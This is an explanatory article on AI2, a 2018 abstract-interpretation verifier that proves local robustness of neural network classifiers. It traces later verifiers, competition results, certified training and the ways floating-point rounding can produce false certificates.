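# AI2's "safety certification" of neural networks and its limits

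## 2018: What AI2 meant by certified safety, and how it proves it

AI2 is a program that tries to prove that a trained neural network's outputs stay within a limit for every input in a set. The user supplies the network, the limit and the set, which is usually infinite. Its typical use is to show that small changes to an image cannot change the label the network gives that image. The name stands for Abstract Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence, and the program is unrelated to the Allen Institute for AI, which is also abbreviated AI2.

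Timon Gehr, Matthew Mirman, Dana Drachsler-Cohen, Petar Tsankov, Swarat Chaudhuri and Martin Vechev, then working at ETH Zurich, published AI2 in 2018. They used the phrase "safety and robustness certification" in their paper's title. AI2 produces real mathematical proofs, but their practical value depends on how large a network the method can handle, whether the proofs still hold given the rounding errors of actual computers, and whether an unchanging label is a good stand-in for safety.

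### Networks and adversarial examples

The networks are chains of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x and computes an affine transformation, W·x + b, where W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants, both fixed once training ends. The layer then applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which turns every negative number into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. In a classifier, the last layer produces one number per label, and the network's answer is the label with the largest number.

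AI2 also handles two layer types common in image recognition. A convolutional layer slides one small table of weights across the picture, and a max pooling layer keeps only the largest number in each patch. Gehr, Mirman and colleagues rewrite the convolutional layer as an affine step with a large W whose entries are mostly zero. They rewrite the max pooling layer as a choice among cases, one for each place where the largest number might be. The proof method then only has to handle affine steps and choices between them.

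An adversarial example is a correctly classified input that has been changed slightly so that the network misclassifies it. The paper illustrates two ways of making one from a picture of a handwritten digit. One attack turns nearly white pixels fully white. The other, the fast gradient sign method, adds a faint noise pattern that the attacker computes from the network itself. This second attack caused an undefended network to misclassify a 0 as a 9.

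Testing can find such inputs but can hardly rule them out. Gehr and colleagues consider a picture of an 8 in which 84 nearly white pixels can each brighten independently. They count more than 10^1154 possible pictures, too many to ever test them all.

### What AI2 sets out to prove

In the paper, a property is a pair (X, C), where X is a set of inputs and C is a set of allowed outputs. The network N satisfies the property if N(x) is in C for every x in X.

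For images, X is a perturbation region, the set of changed inputs that the proof covers. In the brightening region used in the experiments, each pixel whose intensity is at least 1 − δ can take any value between its original intensity and full white (1), and the other pixels stay fixed. For a three-pixel image (0.6, 0.85, 0.9) and δ = 0.2, the region contains every image (0.6, p, q) with p between 0.85 and 1 and q between 0.9 and 1.

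A network is locally robust on X if it gives every input in X the same label. Formally, (X, C) must hold for some label L, where C contains every output list whose largest entry is the one for L. L need not be the correct label. As Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) point out early in their survey of the field, *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, a network that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust but nearly useless. The property is also local because it concerns only one region around one input, so a proof for one picture of an 8 doesn't establish robustness around any other picture.

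### Two senses of "safety"

"Safety property" is a technical term in program verification. Lamport (1977) introduced it in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* for a statement that something will not happen, in contrast to a liveness property, which states that something must happen. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the common gloss that a safety property forbids some "bad thing". In their formal version, any run of the program that violates the property has a definite point after which no continuation could satisfy it.

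They place no other restriction on the bad thing, so it need not harm anyone. In one of their examples, a queue should serve requests in order of arrival, and the bad thing is serving a later request first. Lamport later described safety even more neutrally, as what a program is allowed to do.

AI2's pair (X, C) fits this definition of a safety property exactly. Lamport's first example of a safety property was partial correctness, which says that a program started on a correct input cannot stop with an incorrect output. If X is the set of correct inputs and C is the set of correct outputs, this is AI2's definition. Liveness needs no separate proof because the networks that AI2 analyses have no loops and always finish.

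The AI2 paper also refers to safety in the everyday sense of preventing harm. Its first sentence mentions self-driving cars, malware detection and aircraft collision avoidance. An earlier paper it cites, *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), uses both senses. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues motivate their work by the harm that AI systems could cause in autonomous driving, then define a classification decision as safe if the label stays the same throughout a small neighbourhood of the image. By that definition, even a wrong label counts as safe if it stays the same throughout the neighbourhood. To avoid this, they assume that the user picks a neighbourhood in which every image truly belongs to one class.

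Gehr and colleagues are fairly careful about the scope of their claim. They write that the framework can handle "any safety property", but say in the same sentence that they will focus on robustness. Every property in their experiments is local robustness, either to brightening or to the fast gradient sign attack. In practice, the program also accepts only regions X that a particular kind of shape can describe and sets C that linear inequalities can describe. The conclusion calls AI2 and the approach behind it "a promising step" towards safe and robust AI systems, but this is a hope about preventing harm, which the paper's theorem about sets of numbers does not prove.

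ETH's SRI Lab has continued to use "safety" in this technical sense. Its *Safe Artificial Intelligence* project page lists AI2 among the group's papers, and the lab says its later tool ERAN aims to verify "safety properties" of networks against input perturbations. Elsewhere the usage has shifted slightly. Singh and colleagues list robustness and safety as separate properties, and reserve "safety" for requirements that hold over a whole range of inputs, not just around one sample.

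A certificate from AI2 is a proof that a stated property holds for one network and one perturbation region. In aviation, certification is a much broader process. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes how authorities certify flight software under an international standard, based on reviews, tests and several complementary proof tools. A proof like AI2's could be one piece of evidence in such a process.

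### How the proof works

AI2 uses abstract interpretation, a method Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed in the late 1970s. Engineers already use it on flight control code. The method proves facts about a program by computing with simple shapes that contain all the program's possible values. The family of shapes is called the abstract domain, and AI2 can work with several domains.

The simplest shape is the box, which gives only a range for each variable. A zonotope also captures how variables are related. Each variable is a centre value plus multiples of shared error terms ε₁, ε₂ and so on, which each vary within an interval, so variables that contain the same error term change together. General polyhedra are more precise still, but require far more computation.

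Given a network and a property (X, C), AI2 proceeds as follows.

1. It encloses X in a shape. A zonotope captures the brightening region exactly; in other cases the shape may take in some extra inputs.
2. It pushes the shape through the affine part of the layer. For zonotopes and polyhedra this step is exact.
3. At each ReLU it splits the shape in two, one piece where the number entering the ReLU is at least zero and one where it is negative. The first piece stays as it is. In the second, AI2 sets that number to zero.
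4. It encloses the two pieces in a single new shape and goes on to the next ReLU or the next layer.
5. At the end it checks whether the final shape lies wholly inside C. If so, it has proved the property.

AI2 gives up precision for speed in steps 3 and 4. The part of a zonotope on one side of a cut is usually not a zonotope, so AI2 replaces it with a slightly larger shape that is. The union of two zonotopes is usually not a zonotope either. An exact method would keep every piece. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey that reimplements AI2 and many of its rivals, shows that one input shape can then leave a layer of k neurons as 2^k pieces. Each of those can split again in the next layer. AI2 instead rejoins the pieces and carries one shape forward.

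The guarantee is Theorem 1 of the paper. Write γ(a) for the set of points inside a shape a, f for any function built from affine steps and case choices, and f# for AI2's version of f, which takes a shape and returns a shape. Then

f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f#(a)).

If a point lies in the input shape, its image under f lies in the output shape. Each basic operation (affine step, split, rejoin) is designed to have this property, so any sequence of them has it too. Suppose that S₀ contains X. The first layer's output shape S₁ contains the image of everything in S₀, including X. The second layer's output shape S₂ contains the image of everything in S₁, and so on to the last shape, which must contain N(x) for every x in X. If that last shape lies inside C, then so does every N(x). The extra points that AI2 adds along the way can prevent it from proving a true property, but they can't cause it to prove a false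 one.

A verifier with this guarantee is sound, meaning it never declares a false property proved. The theorem concerns exact real numbers, which computers only approximate. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) states the condition in nearly the same symbols.

### The paper's example

A network with two inputs and two outputs is enough to show both a success and a failure, and Gehr and colleagues work through one. (*Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation*, from 2026, borrows the same numbers.) The set X has four points: (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The affine step is

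y₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ and y₂ = x₂.

It sends the four points to (−1, 1), (1, 1), (−1, 3) and (2, 2), so the smallest true value of y₁ is −1. Suppose the task is to prove that y₁ is at least −2 at this stage.

In the smallest box around X, x₁ ranges from 0 to 2 and x₂ from 1 to 3. The lowest value of 2x₁ − x₂ in that box is 2·0 − 3 = −3, so the proof fails. That value occurs at the box's corner (0, 3), which is not one of the four points.

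The zonotope in the paper is

x₁ = 1 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂ and x₂ = 2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃,

with each ε between −1 and 1. Both coordinates contain ε₁, so the shape leans along the diagonal and leaves the bad corner out. Substituting gives y₁ = 0.5ε₁ + ε₂ − 0.5ε₃. Its minimum is −0.5 − 1 − 0.5 = −2, exactly what the proof needs.

AI2 next applies the ReLU to y₁. It first splits the zonotope by narrowing the interval of the error term ε₂, to [0, 1] for the piece that has to cover y₁ ≥ 0 and to [−1, 0] for the piece that has to cover y₁ < 0. Each piece covers its side of the cut and extends slightly past it. AI2 then sets y₁ to zero in the second piece, which flattens that piece into a line segment from (0, 1) to (0, 3). Here the segment lies inside the first piece, so rejoining the two gives the first piece back. The ReLU on y₂ changes nothing, since y₂ is never below 1.

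To prove that the network always answers with label 2, AI2 must show that y₂ − y₁ is never negative on the final shape. The ε₁ terms cancel and leave

y₂ − y₁ = 2 + ε₃ − ε₂,

with ε₂ between 0 and 1 and ε₃ between −1 and 1. The minimum is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. The proof goes through with a margin of exactly zero, and no method could have done better, because the inputs (1, 1) and (2, 2) produce ties. The paper's check, y₂ ≥ y₁, counts a tie as label 2.

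The same final shape cannot prove a much easier fact, that y₁ is at least 0. This is true because y₁ comes out of a ReLU. But setting ε₁ = −1, ε₂ = 0 and ε₃ = 1 gives the point (−1, 2), which belongs to the shape although the network could never produce it. Boxes can prove that y₁ is at least 0, though they cannot prove the label.

| Quantity | True minimum | Lower bound from boxes | Lower bound from zonotopes |
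|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ before the ReLU | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| y₁ after the ReLU | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| y₂ − y₁ after the ReLU | 0 | −2 | 0 |

A verifier raises a false alarm when it fails to prove a property that is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it can prove every true property. In a short summary of the work, Gehr and colleagues describe AI2's approach as "sound, but incomplete". So when AI2 fails to prove that an image is locally robust, the result does not show whether the region contains an adversarial example or the shapes were just too loose.

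Some incompleteness is unavoidable in the verification of ordinary software. Urban and Miné recall a classical theorem that no automatic tool can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program is correct. For networks of ReLU layers, robustness is decidable, as Singh and colleagues note, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. AI2's false alarms were therefore avoidable in principle, and its designers accepted them in exchange for speed.

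Users can recover some of the precision by having AI2 keep a limited number of zonotopes instead of merging them all into one. *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019) gives an example of a small network with a true robustness property that can be proved with two zonotopes but not with one. Keeping more zonotopes would not make "y₁ is at least 0" provable in the example above, because the imprecision there came from the split, and the rejoining lost nothing. Polyhedra would, because they can represent the cut exactly, but they are far slower on real networks.

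## 2018 to 2026: Which properties could be proved, and for how large a network

Gehr and colleagues tested AI2 on image classifiers that they trained for the purpose on two standard datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST contains 28×28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains 32×32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane and bird. They trained one convolutional network and seven fully connected ones on each dataset. The largest fully connected network, written 9×200, had nine layers of 200 neurons, or 1,800 in all. The convolutional networks had up to 53,000 neurons.

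The AI2 evaluation used ten images from each dataset, each at six brightening bounds δ: 0.001, 0.005, 0.025, 0.045, 0.065 and 0.085. The resulting 60 properties per dataset are not independent, because a larger bound permits every brightening that a smaller one permits. The results therefore describe ten images at six levels of difficulty. The size of the region also depends on the image. If an image has no nearly white pixels, its region contains only the image itself, and the property holds trivially.

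### What AI2 proved in 2018

The choice of shape greatly affected how many properties AI2 could prove. On the MNIST convolutional network, it proved eight of the ten properties with zonotopes and none with boxes, at both δ = 0.025 and δ = 0.045. On the 9×200 MNIST network, it proved 11 of the 60 properties with boxes and 43 with zonotopes. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-10. AI2 proved 25 properties with boxes and 35 with zonotopes on the 9×200 network, and the two shapes did equally well on the convolutional network at the two largest bounds.

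Keeping up to 64 zonotopes instead of one brought the total number of proofs on the 9×200 MNIST network to 45. That total is hard to reconcile with Gehr and colleagues' statement that 64 zonotopes proved more properties than one did at each of the four largest bounds, which would require at least 47 proofs. With either total, switching from boxes to zonotopes added far more proofs than going from one zonotope to 64.

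AI2 finished within 90 seconds on the MNIST convolutional network and within an hour on the CIFAR-10 one. On the fully connected MNIST networks, a proof attempt with a single zonotope took less than ten seconds on average. Using general polyhedra took several days on the smallest networks, which had 60 neurons, so Gehr and colleagues reported no results for polyhedra.

### What a failed proof means

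AI2 gives no counterexample when a proof fails, so the user cannot tell a false alarm from a real violation. Sometimes a more precise shape settles the question. At δ = 0.025, boxes proved none of the ten properties and zonotopes proved eight, so at least eight of the boxes' failures were false alarms. The property remains unproved for the other two images, and may or may not hold.

A complete verifier can always determine whether a property holds, given enough time. Gehr and colleagues compared AI2 with Reluplex, a complete verifier that Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017. Reluplex treats the network as a set of constraints and searches for a counterexample, an input that breaks the property. If it exhausts the search without finding one, the property is true.

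The comparison used the fully connected MNIST networks, because Reluplex did not support convolutional layers, and allowed one hour per property. On networks of up to 600 neurons, Reluplex typically finished within a few minutes. The two programs proved roughly the same properties on these networks, though AI2 proved slightly more because Reluplex crashed on some of them. This suggests that false alarms rarely kept AI2 from proving true properties of small networks.

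AI2 proved many more properties than Reluplex on the larger networks. On the 6×200 network, AI2 with 64 zonotopes proved 57 of 60 properties and Reluplex proved 3. On the 9×200 network, AI2 proved 45 and Reluplex none. Gehr and colleagues also ran Reluplex without a time limit on properties that AI2 had already proved, and it often needed more than 24 hours.

But Reluplex found counterexamples to some of the 9×200 network's properties. AI2 is sound, so those properties must be among the 15 it left unproved. At least some of the 15 were therefore actually violated, and AI2 alone could not have told these violations apart from false alarms.

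### Using AI2 to compare defences

Gehr and colleagues also used AI2 to compare three ways of training a network to resist the fast gradient sign attack. GSS adds a penalty based on that attack during training. Ensemble also uses attacks on other networks. MMSTV trains the network on images altered by a stronger attack, which takes several steps and recomputes the direction of change at each one.

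For each of 20 randomly chosen images x, they computed the attack direction ρ for the network under test. They then looked for the largest δ at which AI2 could prove that the label stays the same on the line

{x + ε·ρ : 0 ≤ ε ≤ δ}.

They approximated this value with a six-step binary search. The average was 0.026 for the undefended network, 0.031 for GSS, 0.042 for Ensemble and 0.209 for MMSTV. The MMSTV network had the largest value on each of the 20 images.

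This is good evidence that MMSTV protects against the fast gradient sign attack and that the other two methods add little, but much weaker evidence about robustness in general. The region is a line, while an MNIST image can vary in 784 directions, one for each pixel. A proof for the line rules out that attack on that image, but not other changes of the same size. Even the multi-step attack used to train the MMSTV network can leave the line. The averages are also lower limits on the true values, so part of the difference could come from AI2's shapes fitting one network more closely than another.

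### Better shapes, and a limit to them

AI2 was soon out of date. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, presented DeepZ, which keeps zonotopes but handles the ReLU differently. Suppose the number x entering a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. DeepZ encloses the output between two parallel lines,

λx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ λx − λl, where λ = u/(u − l).

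For l = −1 and u = 1, the output lies between x/2 and x/2 + 1/2. This band adds one new error term to the zonotope, and DeepZ never splits a shape or rejoins the pieces.

DeepZ reached a verification accuracy of 97% on a network with 88,500 hidden units, in 133 seconds on average. Its regions were harder to verify than AI2's brightening regions because every pixel could move up or down by up to ε = 0.1, whatever its original intensity. For any given image, such a region contains AI2's largest brightening region.

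DeepPoly, published in 2019 by four of the researchers behind DeepZ, replaces zonotopes with a restricted kind of polyhedron. It gives each neuron a lower and an upper bound, which are linear expressions in earlier neurons. To find a neuron's range, it substitutes these expressions backwards, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain. According to Serre, Müller and colleagues in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, this takes on the order of L²N³ operations for L layers of N neurons, compared with LN² for boxes. For ten layers of 1,000 neurons, that is about 10,000 times as many operations.

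Their own program, GPUPoly, runs on graphics processors and uses boxes to skip the backward substitution where it can. If a box shows that a ReLU's input cannot change sign, the ReLU is linear over the whole region and a tighter range would not help. GPUPoly is as precise as DeepPoly and faster on most networks, but it takes as long as DeepPoly on networks trained against multi-step attacks, like MMSTV.

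In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Hadi Salman and colleagues tested whether better shapes could remove most of the remaining false alarms. DeepZ and DeepPoly both enclose each ReLU separately in a convex shape, meaning one without dents or holes. Salman and colleagues computed the best result that any method of this kind could achieve on a range of MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, which took more than 22 years of processor time. Even this optimum barely narrowed the gap between the perturbations that verifiers could prove harmless and those that attacks could exploit. Further progress had to come from either treating several neurons together or going back to separate cases.

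### Splitting only where necessary

The most successful verifiers since then have returned to splitting the problem into cases, using a method called branch and bound. The verifier first computes bounds with a fast method like DeepPoly's. If these bounds don't prove the property, it picks a ReLU whose input could have either sign and splits the problem in two, one part for each sign. The ReLU is linear in each part, so the bounds become tighter. The verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every part or found a counterexample.

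Unlike AI2, branch and bound never rejoins the pieces, and it splits only where the quick bounds fail. This makes it complete for ReLU networks, but each split can double the number of pieces.

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for neural network verifiers. The organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost, and whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limit for each of its properties. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier from a team led by the University of Illinois, finished first among eight teams, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

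It won again in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it decided 3,164 of the 3,373 properties in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which a two-person team built in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool, came second with 3,108. PyRAT, which relies on abstract interpretation with zonotopes as AI2 did, came third with 2,679.

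One of the benchmarks allows a direct comparison with Reluplex. It consists of properties that Reluplex's designers wrote for 300-neuron networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Reluplex's original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 the three leading tools each decided all 186 properties, with a limit of 116 seconds per property.

Participants propose the benchmarks and vote on which ones count, so the 94% is not a success rate for networks in general. Almost a third of the properties belong to a single benchmark of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters (the weights and constants fixed in training), and α,β-CROWN decided all of them. Without that benchmark, its rate drops to 91%. Results on some practical tasks were much worse. On three networks that recognise road signs, no tool proved any of the 45 properties, and α,β-CROWN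 found counterexamples to 36.

The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters that takes full-size photographs. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the network's properties, some of which allow only one pixel to change while others allow every pixel to change. The network is large for exact verification, but 18 selected properties are weak evidence of how often it is robust.

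### Training networks that are easier to verify

Certified accuracy is a better measure because it covers a whole set of test images. Researchers have had to change the networks as well as the verifiers to raise it to a useful level. Certified training makes a network robust in a way that a verifier can confirm. The training program computes bounds on the network's outputs over a region around each training image, then adjusts the weights to improve the worst case allowed by those bounds.

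The bounds that work best here come from boxes, the loosest shapes in AI2's experiments. This is less odd than it sounds, since training can push the network towards weights for which boxes are reasonably tight. One leading method, MTL-IBP, minimises a weighted sum

α·L_ver + (1 − α)·L_adv,

where L_ver is the worst-case error computed with boxes and L_adv is the error on adversarial examples found by an attack. A larger α usually makes more images provable and leaves fewer classified correctly.

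Ladner and colleagues give results for networks trained with this method, each tested on 10,000 images. An ε of 2/255 means every colour value in the image can shift by up to 2 steps on the usual 0–255 scale. Tiny ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Test images and ε | Network | Classified correctly | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
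| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Training for verification greatly reduces ordinary accuracy. Networks trained without regard to verification classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 57% for the one that has to withstand changes of 8/255.

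The last column shows how far the network and the verifier each limit certified accuracy. At 8/255, α,β-CROWN left hardly any images undecided, so a perfect verifier could raise certified accuracy to 36.8% at most. The main limit is the network, which either misclassifies the other images or changes its classification somewhere in the region. At 2/255, the verifier matters more. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but it could be the more robust of the two if enough of its undecided properties are true.

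Progress at the larger ε has been slow. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retuned four training methods, old and new, and found only modest differences between them at 8/255. They also found that researchers commonly choose training settings by looking at results on the test images. When they chose the settings on separate images, every method did worse. The figures in the table probably have the same flaw, since the networks come from the same line of work.

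### ImageNet and language models

Much larger networks have been certified by other methods. One is to build the network so that its output can't change quickly. A function has Lipschitz constant K if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. If a classifier with two labels decides by the sign of f(x), no input change smaller than |f(x)|/K can alter its answer. The constants of successive layers multiply, so K for an ordinary deep network is usually far too large to be useful. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by using weight matrices that preserve distances exactly, which keeps K at 1 through any number of layers.

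They trained networks of this kind with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Earlier such networks mostly had 32 million or fewer. Certified accuracy improved by up to 8% over those networks at ε = 1. Here ε limits the square root of the sum of all squared changes, so it isn't comparable with the figures in the table. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of this size, spread evenly, would move each colour value by less than 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. The method certifies only networks built this way, whereas AI2 was meant to analyse already-trained networks.

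Randomized smoothing, which works with any classifier, adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes the classifier's most common answer. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes it as scaling to larger datasets and models than verification does, with better certified accuracy. Its guarantee applies to the combined vote rather than the original network's answer, and holds only with high probability because it is based on a sample of noisy copies.

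Results for language are much more limited. VNN-COMP includes two small vision transformers, which have the same basic design as language models but only about 70,000 parameters each. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of their 200 properties. A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200, but it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition. Wrong answers would be hard to detect on this benchmark because its designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples. The competition also includes classifiers for sentences, including medical questions and questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proofs cover only the small network that takes those numbers as input.

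*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) goes further and analyses all of the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a small model by current standards. It tests whether the model's predicted next token, a word or piece of a word, stays the same under slight changes to the numbers that represent the text. At ε = 0.002, the method reported that the prediction would stay the same for 40% of 50 samples. The bounds include a safety factor chosen by experiment, so these results are not certificates in AI2's sense. With a factor of 1.5 the rate was 54%, but some of the answers were wrong. The researchers raised the factor to 2, after which random sampling and attacks found no more errors.

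## 2018 to 2026: Whether the proofs survive rounding errors

AI2's soundness theorem is about calculations with real numbers, but both the network and the program that verifies it normally use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of binary digits and rounds each result to fit. In the introduction to their paper, Gehr and colleagues mention 64-bit floating-point numbers only to count the possible brightened pictures of an 8.

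Because of rounding, the order of additions can change the result. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, the next number after 2^53 is 2^53 + 2, so adding 1 to 2^53 gives 2^53 again. Computing 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 from left to right therefore gives 0, while subtracting first gives the correct answer, 1. A single neuron may add up hundreds of products, in an order that depends on the software and the chip. On hardware that does many additions in parallel, the order can change between runs.

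*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) distinguishes two ways rounding can invalidate a proof. The verifier's rounding errors can make its bounds slightly too narrow, and rounding errors in the network itself can produce outputs that it would never give in exact arithmetic.

### Rounding inside the verifier

The ETH group addressed rounding errors in the verifier within months. The DeepZ paper, which Gehr co-wrote later in 2018, lists soundness under floating-point arithmetic as one of the system's four advances. Singh and colleagues replace each coefficient of the zonotope with a small interval, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up. For example, DeepZ encloses a ReLU whose input lies between −1 and 2 in a band with slope 2/3, which has no finite binary form. It stores one number just below 2/3 and one just above it, and carries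 both through the rest of the calculation. It also adds error terms to cover rounding differences caused by the order of additions.

DeepPoly uses the same technique. In *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that DeepPoly would be unsound in floating-point arithmetic without it. They criticise Reluplex and another verifier, Fast-Lin, for this kind of unsoundness, but not AI2. AI2 takes its zonotopes from the software library that DeepPoly builds on, so the program may account for some rounding errors that its theorem doesn't cover.

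### Searching at the edge of what is provable

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020, published in conference proceedings in 2021), Jia and Rinard showed that rounding can lead to false certificates in practice. They cite AI2 but attack two other verifiers: MIPVerify, which is complete, and CROWN, which is incomplete and, like DeepPoly, bounds neurons with linear expressions. They credit DeepZ and DeepPoly with accounting for rounding, at least when the network computes its sums in the straightforward way.

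MIPVerify computes the original label's smallest lead over its closest rival anywhere in the perturbation region. If that lead is positive, the network is locally robust. Rounding can overturn this result only if the lead is tiny, so Jia and Rinard searched for inputs whose smallest lead is tiny. Such inputs exist for any network that classifies some input robustly and doesn't give every input the same label. As the robustly classified input changes gradually into one with a different label, the smallest lead changes continuously from positive to negative, so it takes arbitrarily small positive values along the way.

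Their search had three steps.

1. They darkened a test image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust. They aimed for a point where dimming it by another ten-millionth of the original brightness would make the proof fail.
2. They used MIPVerify to find the image in the region that came closest to changing the label.
3. They made random changes of up to 0.0000002 to the pixels of that image, staying inside the region, until the network's label flipped.

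They tried this on 32 MNIST and 32 CIFAR-10 images, with five ways of computing convolutional layers in the PyTorch software library. The search found a false certificate in 82 of the 320 cases, 66 of them on CIFAR-10. One fast convolution method, which has larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82. Many of the other searches failed because MIPVerify ran out of time before they got close enough to the edge.

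The 82 cases show that false certificates are fairly easy to find around borderline images. Every region was centred on a darkened image chosen to be borderline, so the cases don't measure how often a certificate for an ordinary test image is false.

CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust, but none of the 32 darkened ones. Its loose bounds protected it from rounding errors. Suppose the smallest true lead is 0.0000001 and loose bounds lower CROWN's estimate of it by 0.01. The estimate is then negative, so CROWN issues no certificate. CROWN can only certify an image whose true lead is larger than the looseness, which is usually far larger than the rounding errors.

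But this protection is incidental. It disappears when no ReLU's input changes sign in the region, because the network is then linear there and CROWN's bounds are exact apart from rounding. Jia and Rinard designed a small network like this. CROWN certified it, but they found adversarial examples for all five ways of computing its output. AI2's looseness probably protects most of its certificates too, but not all, because the proof in its paper's worked example has a margin of zero.

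### False certificates around unaltered images

In *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) found violations of robustness guarantees around unaltered test images. They moved away from each image in tiny steps until the network's label changed, then tested whether a verifier would certify the image as robust up to exactly that distance, which a sound verifier would never do.

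β-CROWN, a forerunner of the competition winner α,β-CROWN, wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 images, or 2.6%, on a toy network with a single hidden neuron. On an ordinary network with 100 hidden neurons, a verifier built on an optimisation solver wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671, or 15.83%.

A typical user would face a much lower risk because they would choose the size of the region in advance, rather than setting it at the exact point where the label changes. Jin and colleagues also measured the distances in floating-point arithmetic, so some of their adversarial examples may lie slightly outside the certified region. When they repeated the attack on simple linear classifiers with a guaranteed upper limit on the distance, the highest success rate fell from 23.24% to 0.16%. They did not run this stricter test on neural networks.

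Both groups reject the idea that certifying a slightly larger region than the one that matters is a general solution. Rounding errors grow with the number of operations and the size of the numbers, so no fixed safety margin is always enough. Jin and colleagues report that it is easy to construct a linear classifier whose certificate is false even after subtracting 0.1 from the certified radius. They recommend interval arithmetic with outward rounding, as in DeepZ. This reduced their attack's success rate on random linear classifiers to zero.

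### Proofs about the wrong network

Outward rounding makes the verifier's own calculation trustworthy, but that calculation may still not match the network as deployed. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's output in exact real-number arithmetic, and practically sound if they contain every output the network can produce on the hardware and software that run it.

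For the sum at the start of this section, a verifier that subtracts first computes 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 without rounding and reports the interval [1, 1]. That interval is correct for real numbers, but a network that adds 1 to 2^53 before subtracting outputs 0. If the verifier had followed the network's order, it would have enclosed 2^53 + 1 between 2^53 and 2^53 + 2 and reported [0, 2], which contains both answers.

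Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic is practically sound if it uses exactly the same order of operations and precision as the network. If the hardware may add numbers in any order, there is always some input and some order of addition in the verifier for which the bounds miss a possible output. The same is true of the ETH group's zonotope arithmetic with outward rounding.

They also tested eight verifiers, including MIPVerify, β-CROWN, DeepZ and DeepPoly, on MNIST networks that they had manipulated to behave differently in different computing environments. One of these networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. None of the verifiers was sound in practice. All eight missed a manipulation that depended on precision and the hardest of three that depended on the order of additions.

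The precision result is more worrying than the order-based one, because 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic are both common. The hardest order-based network did not misbehave in any of the eight environments where Szász and colleagues ran it, though it could in others. DeepZ and DeepPoly detected an easier order-based manipulation that MIPVerify and β-CROWN missed. Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck, since their proofs show that neither method is guaranteed to detect such manipulations.

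They did not test AI2. Its theorem covers only real numbers, so there is no reason to expect it to be practically sound.

### Making the network match the proof

One remedy is to fix the order and precision of every operation in the deployed network and have the verifier follow them exactly. Szász and colleagues expect that practically sound verifiers will need strong assumptions of this kind. The user gives up some speed and flexibility. Jia and Rinard point out that switching to a faster convolution method or a lower-precision chip would either invalidate the certificate or require a new analysis. A verifier that instead covered every possible order would probably need a great deal of computation. Szász and colleagues suspect that even finding the order that gives the largest or smallest sum is NP-hard.

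Another remedy is to design the network so that rounding errors can be removed. Suppose every activation is a multiple of s₀ and every weight a multiple of s₁. Each exact sum of products is then a multiple of s₀s₁. If the computed sum is never off by more than E, and s₀s₁ > 2E, rounding it to the nearest multiple of s₀s₁ recovers the exact value, whatever the order of additions. Networks restricted to such values are called quantized. Verification can be both sound and complete for binarized networks, the most extreme kind. But Jia and Rinard note that researchers know much less about training and verifying robust quantized networks than ordinary ones. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which has a bounded rounding error, as a similar way to achieve practical soundness.

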